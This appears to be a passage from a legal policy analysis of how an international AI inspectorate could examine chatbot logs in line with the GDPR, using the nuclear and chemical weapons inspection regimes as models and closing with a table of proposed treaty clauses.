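The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates are based in Vienna and The Hague, but this does not make them subject to the GDPR in the way a local company is. International organisations are usually immune from lawsuits, and nobody may search their archives. In 2020, the UN Secretariat told the European Data Protection Board that the GDPR did not apply to UN bodies, and objected to making data transfers depend on safeguards that conflicted with their immunities.

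The European Data Protection Board accepts that the GDPR does not remove immunities, but says that European bodies must still follow the regulation's transfer rules when they send data to an international organisation. Even an organisation that is immune from the GDPR therefore has to offer safeguards voluntarily if it wants the data. For example, it could set up an internal supervisor that takes no instructions from management and makes binding decisions.

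In July 2025, the European Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation (McGrath and Campinos, *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos*, 2025). European companies can now send the organisation personal data without arranging further safeguards. The decision is subject to periodic review, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission validates transfer of data with European Patent Organisation* (2025).

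An AI inspectorate could apply for the same status, which would be simpler than negotiating safeguards with each country. But the patent organisation had some advantages when it applied. SCL's *EDPB holds recent plenary including opinion on UK adequacy decision* reports that the regulators found the organisation's data protection rules largely aligned with the EU's. All EU member states belong to it, and much of the personal data it handles, such as inventors' names, ends up in published patents. An inspectorate with American and Chinese members would have to adopt comparable rules and show that its member governments could not access the prompts.

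### Confidentiality rules written for states and factories

The standard inspection agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from the early 1970s, requires the agency to request only the information it needs and to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets. The agency may not share what it learns with other states, except in limited reports to its governing board. If a state considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the design on the state's premises and leave it there, which is an early form of on-site-only review.

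The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed annex on confidentiality. Staff of the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must also, where possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify the factory it came from, which is similar to pseudonymising user data.

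These rules, especially the ban on telling other states, would help chatbot users if an AI inspectorate adopted them. But they protect the state or company under inspection, which knows what the inspectors saw and can complain. They give no rights to an employee whose name appears in a factory's records. Under the convention, the OPCW is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the compensation that EU regulators expect.

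Rules of this kind also depend on member states obeying them. In 1999, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the inspectorate's knowledge. An intelligence service would be at least as interested in a large collection of prompts.

Published AI treaties have not filled the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft US-China agreement borrows wording from nuclear agreements on protecting commercial and state secrets and "other confidential information". Users' conversations would presumably count as such information, but the draft does not appear to give users notice or a remedy. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires governments to protect privacy and personal data, but it creates no inspectorate and does not require them to apply it to activities that protect national security.

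### Elements of a workable clause

A clause on log inspections would need to contain at least the following.

| What the treaty should provide | Rule it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A duty on companies to open a fixed number of randomly selected log entries, and further entries only on documented suspicion | The GDPR's legal obligation basis; the Charter's demand for clear and precise rules |
| A promise by each state to change any law that prevents this | The US ban on disclosing content, which only a matching federal exception can lift |
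| A closed list of questions, such as which model answered, and a ban on using the text for intelligence or commercial purposes | Purpose limitation in the GDPR; Opinion 1/15 on vague purposes |
| Examination inside the data centre, with only an agreed result leaving | Strict necessity under the Charter |
| Express permission to process sensitive data where an exact replay requires it, and a ban on searching for it | The GDPR's substantial public interest exception; Opinion 1/15 on sensitive data |
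| Independent overseers who see every selection and can block it | The Charter's requirement of independent supervision; Guidelines 2/2020 |
| Deletion within days of a clean check | Storage limitation in the GDPR; Opinion 1/15 on departed passengers |
| No onward sharing without the consent of the authority or company that supplied the text | Guidelines 2/2020; Opinion 1/15 on other governments |
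| Notice to users whose conversations a person reads, delayed during an investigation | The GDPR's transparency rules; Opinion 1/15 on notice |
| Compensation from the state where the inspection takes place, and binding arbitration against the inspectorate | The right to an effective remedy in the Charter, despite the inspectorate's immunity |
| A right to suspend access to text but not to totals, and protection of earlier data after a state withdraws | The suspension and termination clauses in Guidelines 2/2020 |
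| One named office in each country that approves requests | China's requirement of approval by a "competent authority" |

The provision on compensation may be the hardest to negotiate, because a government would accept liability for inspectors it does not control. The American chemical weapons law shows that a government can accept such liability when it wants inspections enough.

EU institutions and member states can ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on a draft treaty before the EU concludes it. In the Canadian case, the opinion took about two and a half years. Negotiators of an AI treaty could save time by requesting an opinion as soon as the clause on logs is stable.
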